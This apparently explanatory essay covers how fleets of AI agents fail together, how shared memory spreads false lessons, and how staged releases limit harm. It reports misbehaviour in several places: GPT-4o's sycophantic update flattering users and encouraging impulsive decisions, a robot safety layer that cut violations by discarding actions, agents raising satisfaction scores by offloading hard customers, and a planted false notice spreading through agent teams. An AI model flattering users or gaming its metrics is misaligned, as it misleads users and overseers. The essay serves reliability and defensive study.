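Sharing could raise ρ because it mostly removes mistakes that at least one agent can avoid, so a larger proportion of the remaining mistakes will be common to all agents. In Hu and colleagues' test of deliveries, shops and travel, agents learned only from tasks they had completed successfully, and the robots imitated only successful movements. If every agent makes the same mistake, they have no success to copy, so the mistake stays. Agents that read the same lessons may also come to act more alike. *MemBubble* (2026) studies a related effect, in which memory makes a model's responses to open-ended tasks less varied.

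But sharing can also lower ρ. Suppose the payment service is busy in 10% of rounds and its limit makes all hundred agents fail, while in the other rounds each agent fails independently 10% of the time. The average is 19 failures per round, with a standard deviation of 27 and a ρ of 0.47. If one agent learns about the limit and its lesson reaches all the others, the shared failure disappears. Each agent then fails independently 10% of the time, so the average falls to 10, the standard deviation to 3 and ρ to zero. This works because the agents share a cause of failure that one of them can identify and describe.

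Hu and colleagues came closest to measuring joint failure. They ran each of 771 tasks involving deliveries, shops and travel three times, and reported the agent's average completion rate and the shares of tasks it completed in at least one trial and in all three. The correlation between trials can be calculated from these figures. If s₂ is the share of tasks completed in exactly two trials and s₃ the share completed in all three, the chance that two given trials both succeed is s₂/3 + s₃. For Qwen with its own memory, this is 14.3%, about twice the 7.3% expected if the trials were independent, which gives a correlation of 0.36.

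With sharing, Qwen's correlation was 0.38. The correlation went from 0.38 to 0.40 for DeepSeek's model, from 0.26 to 0.24 for Gemma and from 0.24 to 0.25 for Gemini. Sharing therefore made no clear difference to how often the trials failed together. However, each trial started with an empty memory and built its own, so these results don't capture the risk that agents in a fleet with one shared memory fail together because they have read the same lesson.

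Liao and colleagues' test comes closer to what a fleet operator needs. Each of their four agents attempted the same set of household tasks, first with only its own memory and then with shared lessons as well. Counting the tasks that two or more agents failed under each condition would show whether sharing had made their failures more correlated. But only about 2% of attempts in unfamiliar rooms still failed, so a reliable answer would require many more tasks.

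## Shared memory that spreads mistakes

A shared memory spreads false lessons as easily as true ones. In the payment service example, the model that reviews the failed refund job might wrongly conclude that requests were lost and store the advice to send every refund twice.

This mistake can spread in several ways. Another agent with refunds to make may find the record of a program that sends each refund twice, and copy the program. Its own records will then show refunds sent twice, and a model that later searches them for lessons may produce the same advice again, even if someone has deleted the original note. Agents may also repeat the advice in messages until the next agent accepts it because all the others seem to agree.

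### Copying a stored mistake

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied copying in three agents, each with its own memory. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, another predicted a car's path, and the third identified attacks on internet-connected devices. Before each task, software found one to four similar past tasks, depending on the agent, and showed the agent what it had done in them.

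The more a new task resembled one in the agent's memory, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. It helps an agent reuse good solutions, but it also leads the agent to repeat bad ones.

They then compared rules for what to store. Each agent started with 100 or 180 records and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

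| New outputs that enter the memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Only correct ones | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. The health-records agent ended up with about 2,400 records in its memory. Since it got only 13% of its tasks right, at least 86% of the records it had added were wrong.

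A language model that checked outputs before storing them helped the health-records agent a lot, even though at least 58% of the outputs it approved were wrong. It approved about 1,780, but the agent produced only about 750 correct ones. The driving agent did worse with approved outputs than with none, although the minimum share of wrong ones was lower, at 24%. So the share of wrong records doesn't alone determine whether a memory helps. Wrong records may have hurt the health-records agent less because its starting records were of so little use to it.

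Storing only correct outputs worked best on all three tasks. This rule stands in for a careful human reviewer, but Xiong and colleagues applied it by comparing each output with the known answer, which the operator of a working fleet usually doesn't have.

To measure how much the stored mistakes hurt performance, the researchers repeated the driving test with the same retrieved tasks but showed the agent the correct path for each one instead of its own earlier output. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start. When it stored every output, or every output the language model approved, the gap between using its own outputs and using the correct paths widened as it worked. When it stored only correct outputs, the agent using its own outputs caught up with the error-free version and overtook it after about 2,000 tasks. With the correct paths, storing everything and storing only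 approved outputs gave similar results, so the mistakes in the memory mattered more than its size.

Deleting bad records later can also help if the judge is good. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on a task using health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on one involving network attacks. When a language model was the judge, accuracy on the network attack task fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A judge that wrongly approves an output is likely to approve later outputs that copy it, and it may also delete good records.

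Each agent in these experiments read only its own memory, so applying the results to fleets is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe, since a copy of an agent has no obvious reason to treat another copy's record differently from its own. But sharing would change how fast a mistake spreads and how many agents make it together.

The health-records agent looked up four records per task, so when it stored every output, it read each record about four times on average. A hundred agents sharing one memory would read and write a hundred times as much, so each record would still be read about four times, but in about a hundredth of the time and usually by different agents. Storing only correct outputs left fewer records, so the agent read each one more than nine times on average. A strict filter lets in fewer mistakes, but any that get through will reach more tasks.

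If a shared record is as likely to be wrong as separate records would be, sharing doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but all the agents that follow the shared record make the same ones.

### Inferring the same mistake again

Deleting a false lesson stops agents from reading it, but they may infer it again from the work it influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*.

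In the refund example, an agent that has read the false advice might send each of 50 refunds twice. The job is small enough that the service refuses no requests, and every customer is paid. If the accounting check covers only missing refunds, the job counts as a success. Removing the original advice doesn't change the job's trajectory, so a model that later compares successful refund jobs will still find that the agents sent each request twice, and it may recommend the practice again.

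Wang and colleagues tested a single agent with three base models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop (a simulated online shop), and ScienceWorld (a text simulation of elementary science experiments). In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 tasks and updated its memory, then the researchers tested it on separate tasks with the memory frozen. They ran the whole experiment three times. The table shows success rates after the last round.

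| What the agent keeps | Average of all nine combinations | Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld | Gemma 4 31B on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 9.4% | 44.2% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| Lessons | 49.0% | 18.9% | 46.7% |
| Trajectories and lessons | 49.3% | 7.2% | 56.3% |
| Trajectories, with fresh lessons for each task | 59.9% | 30.6% | 54.1% |

In the last row, the agent makes new lessons when it needs them and throws them away afterwards. This method did best in seven of the nine combinations.

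The most striking result is Llama's 7.2% success rate with both kinds of memory, which was lower than its rate with none. Llama succeeded in 13 of 180 attempts (three runs of 60 ScienceWorld tasks) with both kinds of memory, 17 with none, and 55 with fresh lessons. The difference between 13 and 17 could easily be luck, but the gap between 13 and 55 is far too large for that.

Llama's failures with both kinds of memory may have had little to do with false beliefs about science. The agent called the model only 1.15 times per task, versus 5.25 when it kept only trajectories, so most attempts must have ended almost immediately. Wang and colleagues considered early stopping a possible explanation but did not establish what caused it.

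Stored lessons often helped, but storing trajectories alone usually worked better. An agent that kept only lessons beat one without memory in all nine combinations, and an agent that kept both lessons and trajectories did so in eight. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, keeping both gave the highest score, though its lead over fresh lessons was well within the variation between runs.

The most direct evidence comes from a comparison of two versions of an agent. Both used new guidance for the current task, but one then discarded it and the other stored it for later. With Llama, storing the guidance cut success on household chores from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below the 29.3% without memory. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, success fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Both models also did worse in the online shop when they stored the guidance. Keeping lessons therefore did harm, but the comparison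 doesn't establish how, because the agent could both read an old lesson directly and infer it again.

Wang and colleagues traced where lessons came from. For each trajectory, they noted which stored lessons were in the agent's prompt and treated these as "parents" of any lesson inferred from that trajectory. They flagged a lesson if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved that lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged too. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama on household chores.

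Error reproduction would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. If a lesson and its parent both concern a difficult kind of task, both will be associated with failure even if their advice is sound. The flag is also unreliable for rarely used lessons, because a lesson can be flagged after only three retrievals. If an agent succeeds half the time whatever it reads, a harmless lesson that it retrieves exactly three times has about a 50% chance of being flagged. Wang and colleagues give no group sizes for the comparison and acknowledge that they did not recheck the totals against the original logs. Nobody compared the text of a false lesson with that of its descendants to see whether they contained the same error.

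In another test, they deliberately gave Qwen false lessons. Of 30 tasks involving everyday apps, it solved 23% without lessons, 40% with useful ones and 20% with false ones. Compared with having no lessons, it solved about five more tasks with the useful ones and about one fewer with the false ones. A false rule can thus do little immediate damage, which makes it harder to detect.

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose drawing fresh lessons for each task. Software retrieves up to five similar trajectories, and the agent either reads them as they are or gets guidance that a model writes from them, such as a plan based on successes or a warning based on failures. A selection rule favours whichever option has worked best on similar tasks. The method averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for an agent that read only trajectories, so its better results did not require more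 calls.

The remedy does not break the loop entirely, because bad guidance still shapes the trajectories that stay in the memory. The agent also has to work out even reliable lessons again each time. Filtering lessons before storage has had mixed results. When GPT-5.5 checked each lesson, success in the online shop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that kept only lessons. But giving the approved lessons to the agent that made fresh ones lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

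Fresh lessons might have a further advantage for a fleet. A hundred agents that read the same stored lesson will probably all make the same mistake if it is wrong, but they might not if each draws its own conclusions from the records. However, agents that share a base model and read the same trajectories may also draw the same wrong conclusion. Wang and colleagues' experiments used single agents, so they can't show whether fresh lessons would make a fleet less likely to repeat the same mistake.

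### Accepting what other agents repeat

Experiments have tested whether AI agents in a group are more likely to accept a false claim when others repeat it. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) looks for an equivalent in AI agents of the Mandela effect, in which many people share a false memory, such as Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s. The researchers asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first alone, then again after a conversation in which other agents, as instructed, argued for a particular wrong answer.

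On average, the conversation turned correct answers into wrong ones about half the time, ranging from 15% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 69% for Qwen3-32B. When the other agents played roles, such as an expert or a doubter who is gradually persuaded, the average rose to 57%, although four of the 13 models were misled slightly less often.

Xu and colleagues also tested something closer to a shared memory. They condensed the conversation into a short note of its conclusions, then questioned the model again by itself with the note as background. After conversations without roles, the average rate fell from 50% to 39%, but the change varied widely between models. GPT-5's rate fell from 27% to 3%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's barely changed, from 53% to 49%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 62% to 85%, so the note misled it more than the conversation had. A summary can leave out who made a claim and how weak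 the evidence was, which might explain the increase.

The results for notes from conversations with roles are less reliable, because the published figures contradict one another. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong by itself, and the note reportedly changed only 1.7% of its correct answers. Its error rate with the note should therefore be at most 19%, but the reported rate is 39%. The figures for most of the other models are inconsistent in the same way.

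Repetition mattered less than one might expect. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single other agent changed about 37% of correct answers, and seven agents changed about 56%. Adding more agents had little further effect. Groups with roles were most persuasive with six members and less persuasive when larger. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model gives less weight to a large group when its members agree so closely, but this is a guess.

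Agents in a working fleet are not usually instructed to mislead one another, but they can still all give the same false answer if they share a base model that leads them to the same mistake. What happened in the experiment might then happen to an agent that would have been right alone, perhaps because it has a different model or better information.

Telling GPT-4o to settle on its own answer before considering the other agents' claims cut its rate from 46% to 18%. Training can have a similar effect but can also go too far. Llama 3.1 8B changed 99.5% of its correct answers after conversations with roles, and training on examples of resisting false claims cut this to 18.2%. But the trained model also abandoned 38.5% of its correct answers when the other agents agreed with them. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced this to 1.1%, while false claims still changed 21.5% of correct answers.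 An agent trained only to resist false claims would gain very little from a shared memory.

A false claim can also spread through ordinary messages between agents working on the same task. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built teams of agents with six common software frameworks and put an outdated notice about moving a data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams where one agent's job was to review the work.

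Their model of this process works in rounds. Let s_i be the probability that agent i relies on the claim, β the chance that another agent's message persuades it in one round, and δ the chance that it drops the claim. The probability in the next round is

s_i(next) = (1 − δ)s_i + (1 − s_i)[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j)]

where the product covers all the agents j whose messages agent i reads. For teams in which all agents could see one another's messages, the best fit was β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. An agent that reads messages from three others who already rely on the claim has a 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, chance of adopting it in the next round.

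If every agent reads m others, a claim that few agents hold at first spreads when βm is greater than δ. With the fitted values, m = 1 is enough. Nagaraj and Lee's threshold for contagion was harder to cross, because a compromised agent in their model has a limited chance of passing a fault to each contact. Here, an agent that holds the claim gets another chance to pass it on in every round, so the claim keeps spreading unless agents correct it about as fast as they repeat it.

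How far the claim spread also depended heavily on where it entered the team. In LangGraph, where a supervisor coordinates the other agents, a claim that started with the supervisor reached the whole team, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. Checking what a coordinating agent passes on is therefore likely to prevent more errors than checking a worker equally carefully.

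The result for the five frameworks overstates how gullible the agents were, because they are supposed to follow their instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely affected the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT, where it affected the result on 47% of multi-step mathematics and logic problems.

Agents may treat a lesson from memory more like an instruction than an ordinary message. In Wang and colleagues' system, software adds guidance to the system prompt, which holds an agent's standing instructions. If agents give this guidance the same weight as their other instructions, a false shared lesson would spread more like the outdated notice than like a stray remark. Comparing how the same false lesson spreads from the system prompt and from an ordinary message would test this.

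### Tracing lessons to their source

An operator who discovers that the refund advice is false also needs to find any other lessons that repeat it in different words and the trajectories in which agents followed it. If the memory records which lessons an agent had read before each task, and which trajectories each lesson came from, software can find these lessons and trajectories and remove them or mark them for review.

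Such records would also let software discount the successes of agents that had already read a lesson when counting evidence for it. Under the rule in *MemCo*, two successful episodes are enough to share a lesson. But if the agent in the second episode was already following the lesson, its success adds much less evidence than an independent discovery would. In the refund example, sending everything twice appears to work every time an agent tries it.

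Xie and colleagues built a similar record for messages between agents. Their software splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree, returns contradictory ones to the sender for correction, and either checks the rest or labels them as uncertain. In tests with a planted false claim, the software kept the claim out of the final result in 89% of runs at its lightest setting and 94% at its strictest. Asking agents to review their own messages kept it out in only 32%.

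The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens, the units in which models process text, for each usable result, compared with 21,000 for the setting that used the fewest. The method also depended on blocking the false claims it found. When Xie and colleagues turned off that step, only 3% of runs ended without the error, about the same as with no protection. The researchers had themselves built the reference information used to check claims, so the method would probably do less well where nobody has collected the relevant facts.

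Keeping raw trajectories makes it possible to check a lesson against what happened, but they contain customers' names and amounts, which software should remove before sharing. A company that runs agents for several clients may have to keep each client's trajectories separate and share only the lessons. That protects privacy, but lessons alone did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests. The trajectories in those tests were also correctly labeled as successes or failures. Without such labels, raw records can make poor shared memory, as Hu and colleagues found with unfiltered attempts.

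### Expiry and access

A lesson can be correct when an agent stores it and wrong a month later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that an old memory can override what an agent observes now, because nothing marks it as out of date. The survey covers 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it.

A simple form of expiry deletes records that agents haven't looked up recently. Xiong and colleagues used it to shrink the health-records memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. For network attacks, the memory shrank from 860 records to 148 and accuracy fell from 63.3% to 61.8%. Deleting unused records saves space but is a poor way to remove old mistakes, because agents may look up an outdated note about a large supplier's invoices more often than any other. Such a note needs an expiry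 date or a check against a recent invoice.

Newer notes can also replace old ones automatically, although this is easy to get wrong. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a test of MemClaw, a memory service for fleets, run by a team that includes its developers. MemClaw can detect that a new memory contradicts an old one and mark the old one as replaced, but a filter that rejects near-duplicates runs first. If an old note says that a supplier prints the due date at the top right, and a correction says top left, the two differ by only one word. The filter could reject the correction as a duplicate, leaving the wrong note in use.

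The test also found a fault in how MemClaw limits who can read a memory. MemClaw can restrict a memory to one agent, a team or a whole customer organisation. Its search function applied these limits, but an agent could read any memory in its organisation by requesting it by identification number. The developers fixed this during the study.

Tracing worked better. The team created 50 four-step chains of memories, with each memory derived from the one before, and the service identified the right writer at every step. But a service that failed on 6% of such chains would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 50. The team also observed no leaks between fleets. They tested only their own service, and they measured how it stored and delivered memories, not whether agents that use it make fewer mistakes. Measuring that would require giving the same tasks to agents with and without these controls.

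Limits on access can contain a false lesson before anyone notices it. If a hundred agents are split into ten groups of ten, and each agent can read only its own group's lessons, a false lesson reaches only ten agents. A useful lesson also reaches only ten, so each of the other groups may have to make the original mistake before learning from it. An operator can prevent some of these repeated mistakes by trying a lesson in one group before sharing it with the rest.

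## Releasing changes in stages

Software companies have long released updates in stages. The first group to receive an update is called a canary, after the birds miners took underground to detect poisonous gas.

1. The operator chooses a small first group that gets the same mix of tasks as the rest of the fleet.
2. It decides what to measure, and compares the group with agents that run the old version on the same days.
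3. It waits long enough for faults to occur and for someone to notice them.
4. It applies a stopping rule fixed beforehand, such as withdrawing the change if errors exceed a certain number.
5. If the group stays within the limit, the operator gives the change to a larger group and repeats the comparison.
6. It keeps the old version ready throughout, so that it can go back at once.

For a changed prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, which is enough to detect some faults but not others. Suppose 5 of 100 invoice agents receive an update, each agent handles 40 invoices a day, and the old version gets 2% of them wrong. The five agents would make about four mistakes a day with the old version, and eight if the update doubles the error rate. An operator who withdraws the update if there are eight or more mistakes on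 the first day would catch a doubled error rate only about 55% of the time, and would reject a harmless update about 5% of the time. If the operator instead waits five days and withdraws the update at 29 or more mistakes, they would catch the doubled rate about 97% of the time, with about 3% false alarms. Using the one-day rule on each of the five days would reject a harmless update more than a fifth of the time.

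The total harm from a bad change is roughly the extra failures per agent per day, times the number of agents that have the change, times the days until someone corrects it. In this example, the update adds 0.8 mistakes per agent per day. Over five days, it causes 400 extra mistakes if all hundred agents have it and 20 if only five do.

This advantage mostly disappears if mistakes take longer to surface than the operator waits before expanding the release. If the company learns of wrong payment dates only when suppliers complain three weeks later, the whole fleet will have had the update since day five. By the time suppliers complain, the fleet will have made 1,300 extra mistakes, compared with 1,680 without staging.

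### CrowdStrike's detection rules

CrowdStrike's security software, called a sensor, runs on its customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of the sensor first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company didn't use these stages for new detection rules, which tell the sensor what to look for. On 19 July 2024 it released a file of rules that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it, and it withdrew the file 78 minutes later.

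CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to rules that could check 21 values when the sensor supplied only 20. The July file was the first with a rule that checked the 21st value, which made the sensor read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows. The flaw had been in the sensor since February. Testing, the staged release of the sensor and four earlier sets of rules did not expose it because all of those rules accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor never tried to read it.

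CrowdStrike had released the February version of its software, which contained the flaw, in stages, but this didn't reveal the flaw because nothing triggered it. Staging the July file would very probably have revealed it, since computers that received the file crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a common kind of notification. Staying a version behind protected customers only if their version was older than the February one, because that version and all later ones read the same file.

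Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet loaded it, but did not repair the others. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later. The delay in the formula for harm therefore lasts until the agents work again, which can be long after the operator withdraws the change. The update was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so an hour's wait would probably have done little harm.

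New rules now go to a canary group first, then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install them.

### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and uses a machine-learning model to distinguish people from bots. A file lists the features of a request that the model considers. Cloudflare generated a new version of this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

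On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers were gradually changing permissions on the database that produced this file (Cloudflare, 2025). The parts of the database they had already changed listed many features twice. The file normally had about 60 features, but the faulty version had more than 200, the limit in the software that routes traffic. That software failed when it tried to load the file, and visitors to many websites saw error pages.

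The engineers had staged the change to the database, but the files it produced went to the whole network. Staging made the fault harder to diagnose, because each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team first suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem three minutes after customers began to see errors, but the team took almost three hours to find the cause and stop the bad files. An old version doesn't help much until someone knows which part of the system to restore.

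If an operator tries a new model for writing lessons on one server, but all the agents read from one shared memory, the model's lessons still reach the whole fleet, and the agents could all fail in the same way. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the things a release of an agent may have to cover, along with the program itself.

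After a second outage in December, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to treat configuration changes like new software. The company already released software to its employees first, then to free customers, then to growing shares of the rest, and its systems could reverse a release automatically. Under the plan, each team must define the measurements that indicate success or failure, the steps of the release and what happens if a step fails. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. A new tool, Snapstone, bundles configuration changes and releases them gradually.

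Cloudflare's software now keeps using the last good file if it can't read a new one. That alone would have prevented most of the November outage. Cloudflare says the same fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it, which is believable because the failure was immediate and obvious. But in the parts of the network where changes reach free customers first, the first stage could miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

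### A test that rewarded the fault

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic, even though OpenAI had tested it on a small group before releasing it to everyone. ChatGPT flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks. The model did well on automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off". In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI sided with the users and released it to everyone on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, the release had clearly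 been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial with the same measurements would only have made OpenAI more confident in its decision. People often like answers that agree with them, so the model's tendency to agree too much probably raised the ratings that were meant to reveal it. The update had also added user ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly tested whether the model had become better at earning the kind of ratings it was trained on.

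Releasing the update to users more slowly might still have helped. If the rollout had paused at 5% of users, the update would have reached about 25 million people a week, which is surely enough to produce complaints. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early-access phase for some updates. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when the trial with users looks good.

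The same kind of error can occur with a measurement that doesn't depend on opinion. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for simulated robots that cut rule violations by 98–100% on five of six tasks. It did so by discarding most of the robots' actions, and the robots never completed a task. An operator who counted only violations would have released it to the whole fleet.

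### Measured releases of agents in 2026

Several companies now release AI agents in stages, but they mostly publish how much the new versions improved. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of ten versions of an agent that handles missing bank cards at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. Each version started with 1% of the traffic and then received more. Compared with a basic agent that could only look up articles or call a person, customer satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of customers who needed no human help rose by 29 points. One version brought almost no gain in satisfaction.

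Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to human staff. Tracking both measures reveals this, and OpenAI's trial needed a second measure of that kind. But the Nubank results don't include the number of faults caught in the 1% stage, so we can't tell how much harm that stage prevented.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which half of the users got a support agent with automatically improved prompts and the other half kept the old one. The share of questions resolved without human help rose by 9.0 points, and the system's accuracy in directing requests rose by 30.6 points. The team stopped the trial after two weeks instead of the planned four, using a statistical correction for repeated checks of the results.

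An even split measures a benefit quickly, but a harmful version would have reached half of the users, ten times as many as in a 5% canary. LinkedIn uses smaller steps elsewhere, trying new methods in new workflows with little traffic before extending them. It also had a fallback ready when bad data got into a search index that takes hours to rebuild. Engineers redirected the agent's queries to a safe collection of documents and restored service within minutes.

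Qin and colleagues came closer to measuring how well such checks catch faults. They deliberately made twelve robot skills worse and tried to release them. A test before release rejected all twelve, though the researchers had set its threshold in a way that nearly guaranteed this. The test also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that had nothing wrong with them. A second check, which looked for a drop in performance after release, caught nine of the twelve. Its three misses all came from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so its failures were correlated.

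Rejecting more than a fifth of good updates is harmful if the current version makes mistakes that those updates would fix. But if a lenient test allows each release to be one percentage point worse than the one before, an agent can become ten points worse over ten releases without failing a test. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, therefore proposes comparing an agent's essential abilities with those of a fixed earlier version. Before a change goes to a canary, it must also pass on new tasks that were not used to develop it.

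Lonkar has not tried the method on a real agent. With the inequality the method uses, it takes about 15,000 tasks to show with 95% confidence that a new version of an agent is no more than two points worse than the old one, even if both do equally well. Checking whether the automatic grader is biased takes more tasks.

None of these trials released the same faulty updates both with and without stages, so for now we can only calculate how much protection staging gives.

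### What forty robotaxis can reveal

Suppose a company has 4,000 robotaxis that each make 20 trips a day, and it installs an update on 40 of them. These 40 make 800 trips a day, and the full fleet makes 80,000. The table shows how long different faults take to appear on average if the cars run into them independently. The exception is the last row, where the fault appears only during a citywide event such as a power cut.

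| Fault appears | Average wait, 40 cars | Average wait, 4,000 cars | Chance that the 40 cars reveal it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 trips | 30 hours | 18 minutes | Nearly 100% |
| Once in 10,000 trips | 12.5 days | 3 hours | 91% |
| Once in 100,000 trips | 125 days | 30 hours | 21% |
| In a citywide event, once in 1,000 days | 1,000 days | 1,000 days | 3% |

Testing an update on the small group reveals the most frequent fault within days and causes few failures. If it takes three days to notice the fault and withdraw the update, the 40 cars fail two or three times, whereas the full fleet would have failed 240 times. A fault that appears once in 100,000 trips will probably go undetected in a month of testing, and the full fleet will then encounter it about every 30 hours.

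After 30 days without a fault, the 40 cars have made 24,000 clean trips. If a fault appears with probability p on each trip, the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 24,000, the 95% upper bound is about 1 in 8,000, so the company can't rule out a fault that would appear ten times a day across the full fleet. To lower the bound to 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 clean trips, which would take 40 cars just over a year. A second stage with 400 cars would make that many trips in 37.5 days, and the full fleet would make them in less than four days.

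The full fleet is therefore much better than the canary at detecting rare faults that affect one car at a time. The company limits the harm by correcting the fault quickly once it appears. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 trips and the company takes ten days to fix it, the fleet will have about eight incidents.

If a fault appears only during a citywide event such as a power cut, a larger fleet doesn't reveal it sooner, and the first such event can stop every car with the faulty version. Trip counts are misleading here, because 80,000 trips on a day without a power cut provide no evidence about how the cars handle one. A first group of cars could also easily miss the conditions involved in Waymo's flood and work-zone recalls if it ran in a dry month or on nights without roadworks.

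Comparing the two groups on the same days, rather than this week's cars with last week's, keeps a storm from making a good update look bad, since the cars with the old version drive through it too. However, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that when operators retrain a model in response to changing conditions, the data for both the new version and the comparison come from a period in which conditions are still shifting. A model retrained during a wet month may do well in a canary that same month and badly once the roads dry.

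An operator can also create the rare conditions instead of waiting for them. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes Ponduru's recommendation to replay past situations and test in an isolated environment before the canary. For robotaxis, that could mean replaying recordings of floods, closed lanes and dark traffic lights. These tests cover only conditions that someone has recorded or thought of. Nobody had thought to test CrowdStrike's 21st value, for example.

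### Trying a lesson on a few agents first

A shared memory could release its lessons in stages too. Lonkar includes memory changes among the updates that should go through a canary. LinkedIn's support system keeps lasting knowledge only in numbered versions, which go through checks and a staged release. But the system's trial tested new prompts, search and evaluation together, so the results can't be credited to how it handles memory. Staged release of individual lessons is still a proposal, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a fleet.

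In the example of the false refund advice, the shared store would show the new lesson to five of the hundred agents, and software would compare their refunds with those of the other 95. The five agents' trajectories would have to stay out of the store during the trial, because the other agents could otherwise copy the practice from them without reading the lesson.

The choice of measurement matters as much here as it did for GPT-4o. If the accounting check covered only missing refunds, the trial would succeed and the lesson would go to every agent.

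Only jobs to which the lesson applies count as evidence, and there may be few of them. If each agent handles refunds once every ten days, five agents do 15 such jobs in a month. Even if none of them fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 18%. A useful lesson about a rare problem might stay on trial for months while the other agents keep making the mistake it would prevent.

A fleet may also write dozens of lessons a day, too many to test one at a time. The store could show each lesson to its own random group of five agents, so that many trials run at once. Lessons that do harm only in combination would be hard to find this way. Carlini's compiler project had a similar problem with pairs of files that failed only together. OpenAI thinks several changes to GPT-4o that had looked good separately may have produced the sycophancy together.

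Operators could reserve the full procedure for lessons that lead to irreversible actions, such as payments. A lesson about where to find a file could go to every agent at once, since an agent loses only a few seconds if the lesson is wrong.

### When a fix should skip stages

Slow release also delays safety fixes. While 40 cars test a correction for a dangerous fault, the other 3,960 still have the fault.

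Let h be the harm per day that the fix would prevent across the fleet, and T the number of days that staging would add. Let f be the probability that the fix is itself faulty, H the harm per day it would then cause across the fleet, and D the number of days before the operator withdraws it. Leaving out the small first group, immediate release does less harm on average if

(1 − f)hT > fHD

Suppose a known fault causes two dangerous incidents a day and staging the fix would take a week. The fix has a 5% chance of being faulty, and a faulty fix would cause 40 incidents before the company withdrew it a day later. Waiting would allow an average of about 13 incidents (0.95 × 2 × 7), while immediate release would cause an average of 2 (0.05 × 40), so the company should release the fix at once. But if a faulty fix would stop all 4,000 cars in traffic, immediate release would cause an average of 200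 stopped cars. Staging is then better if a stopped car is more than about a fifteenth as bad as an incident.

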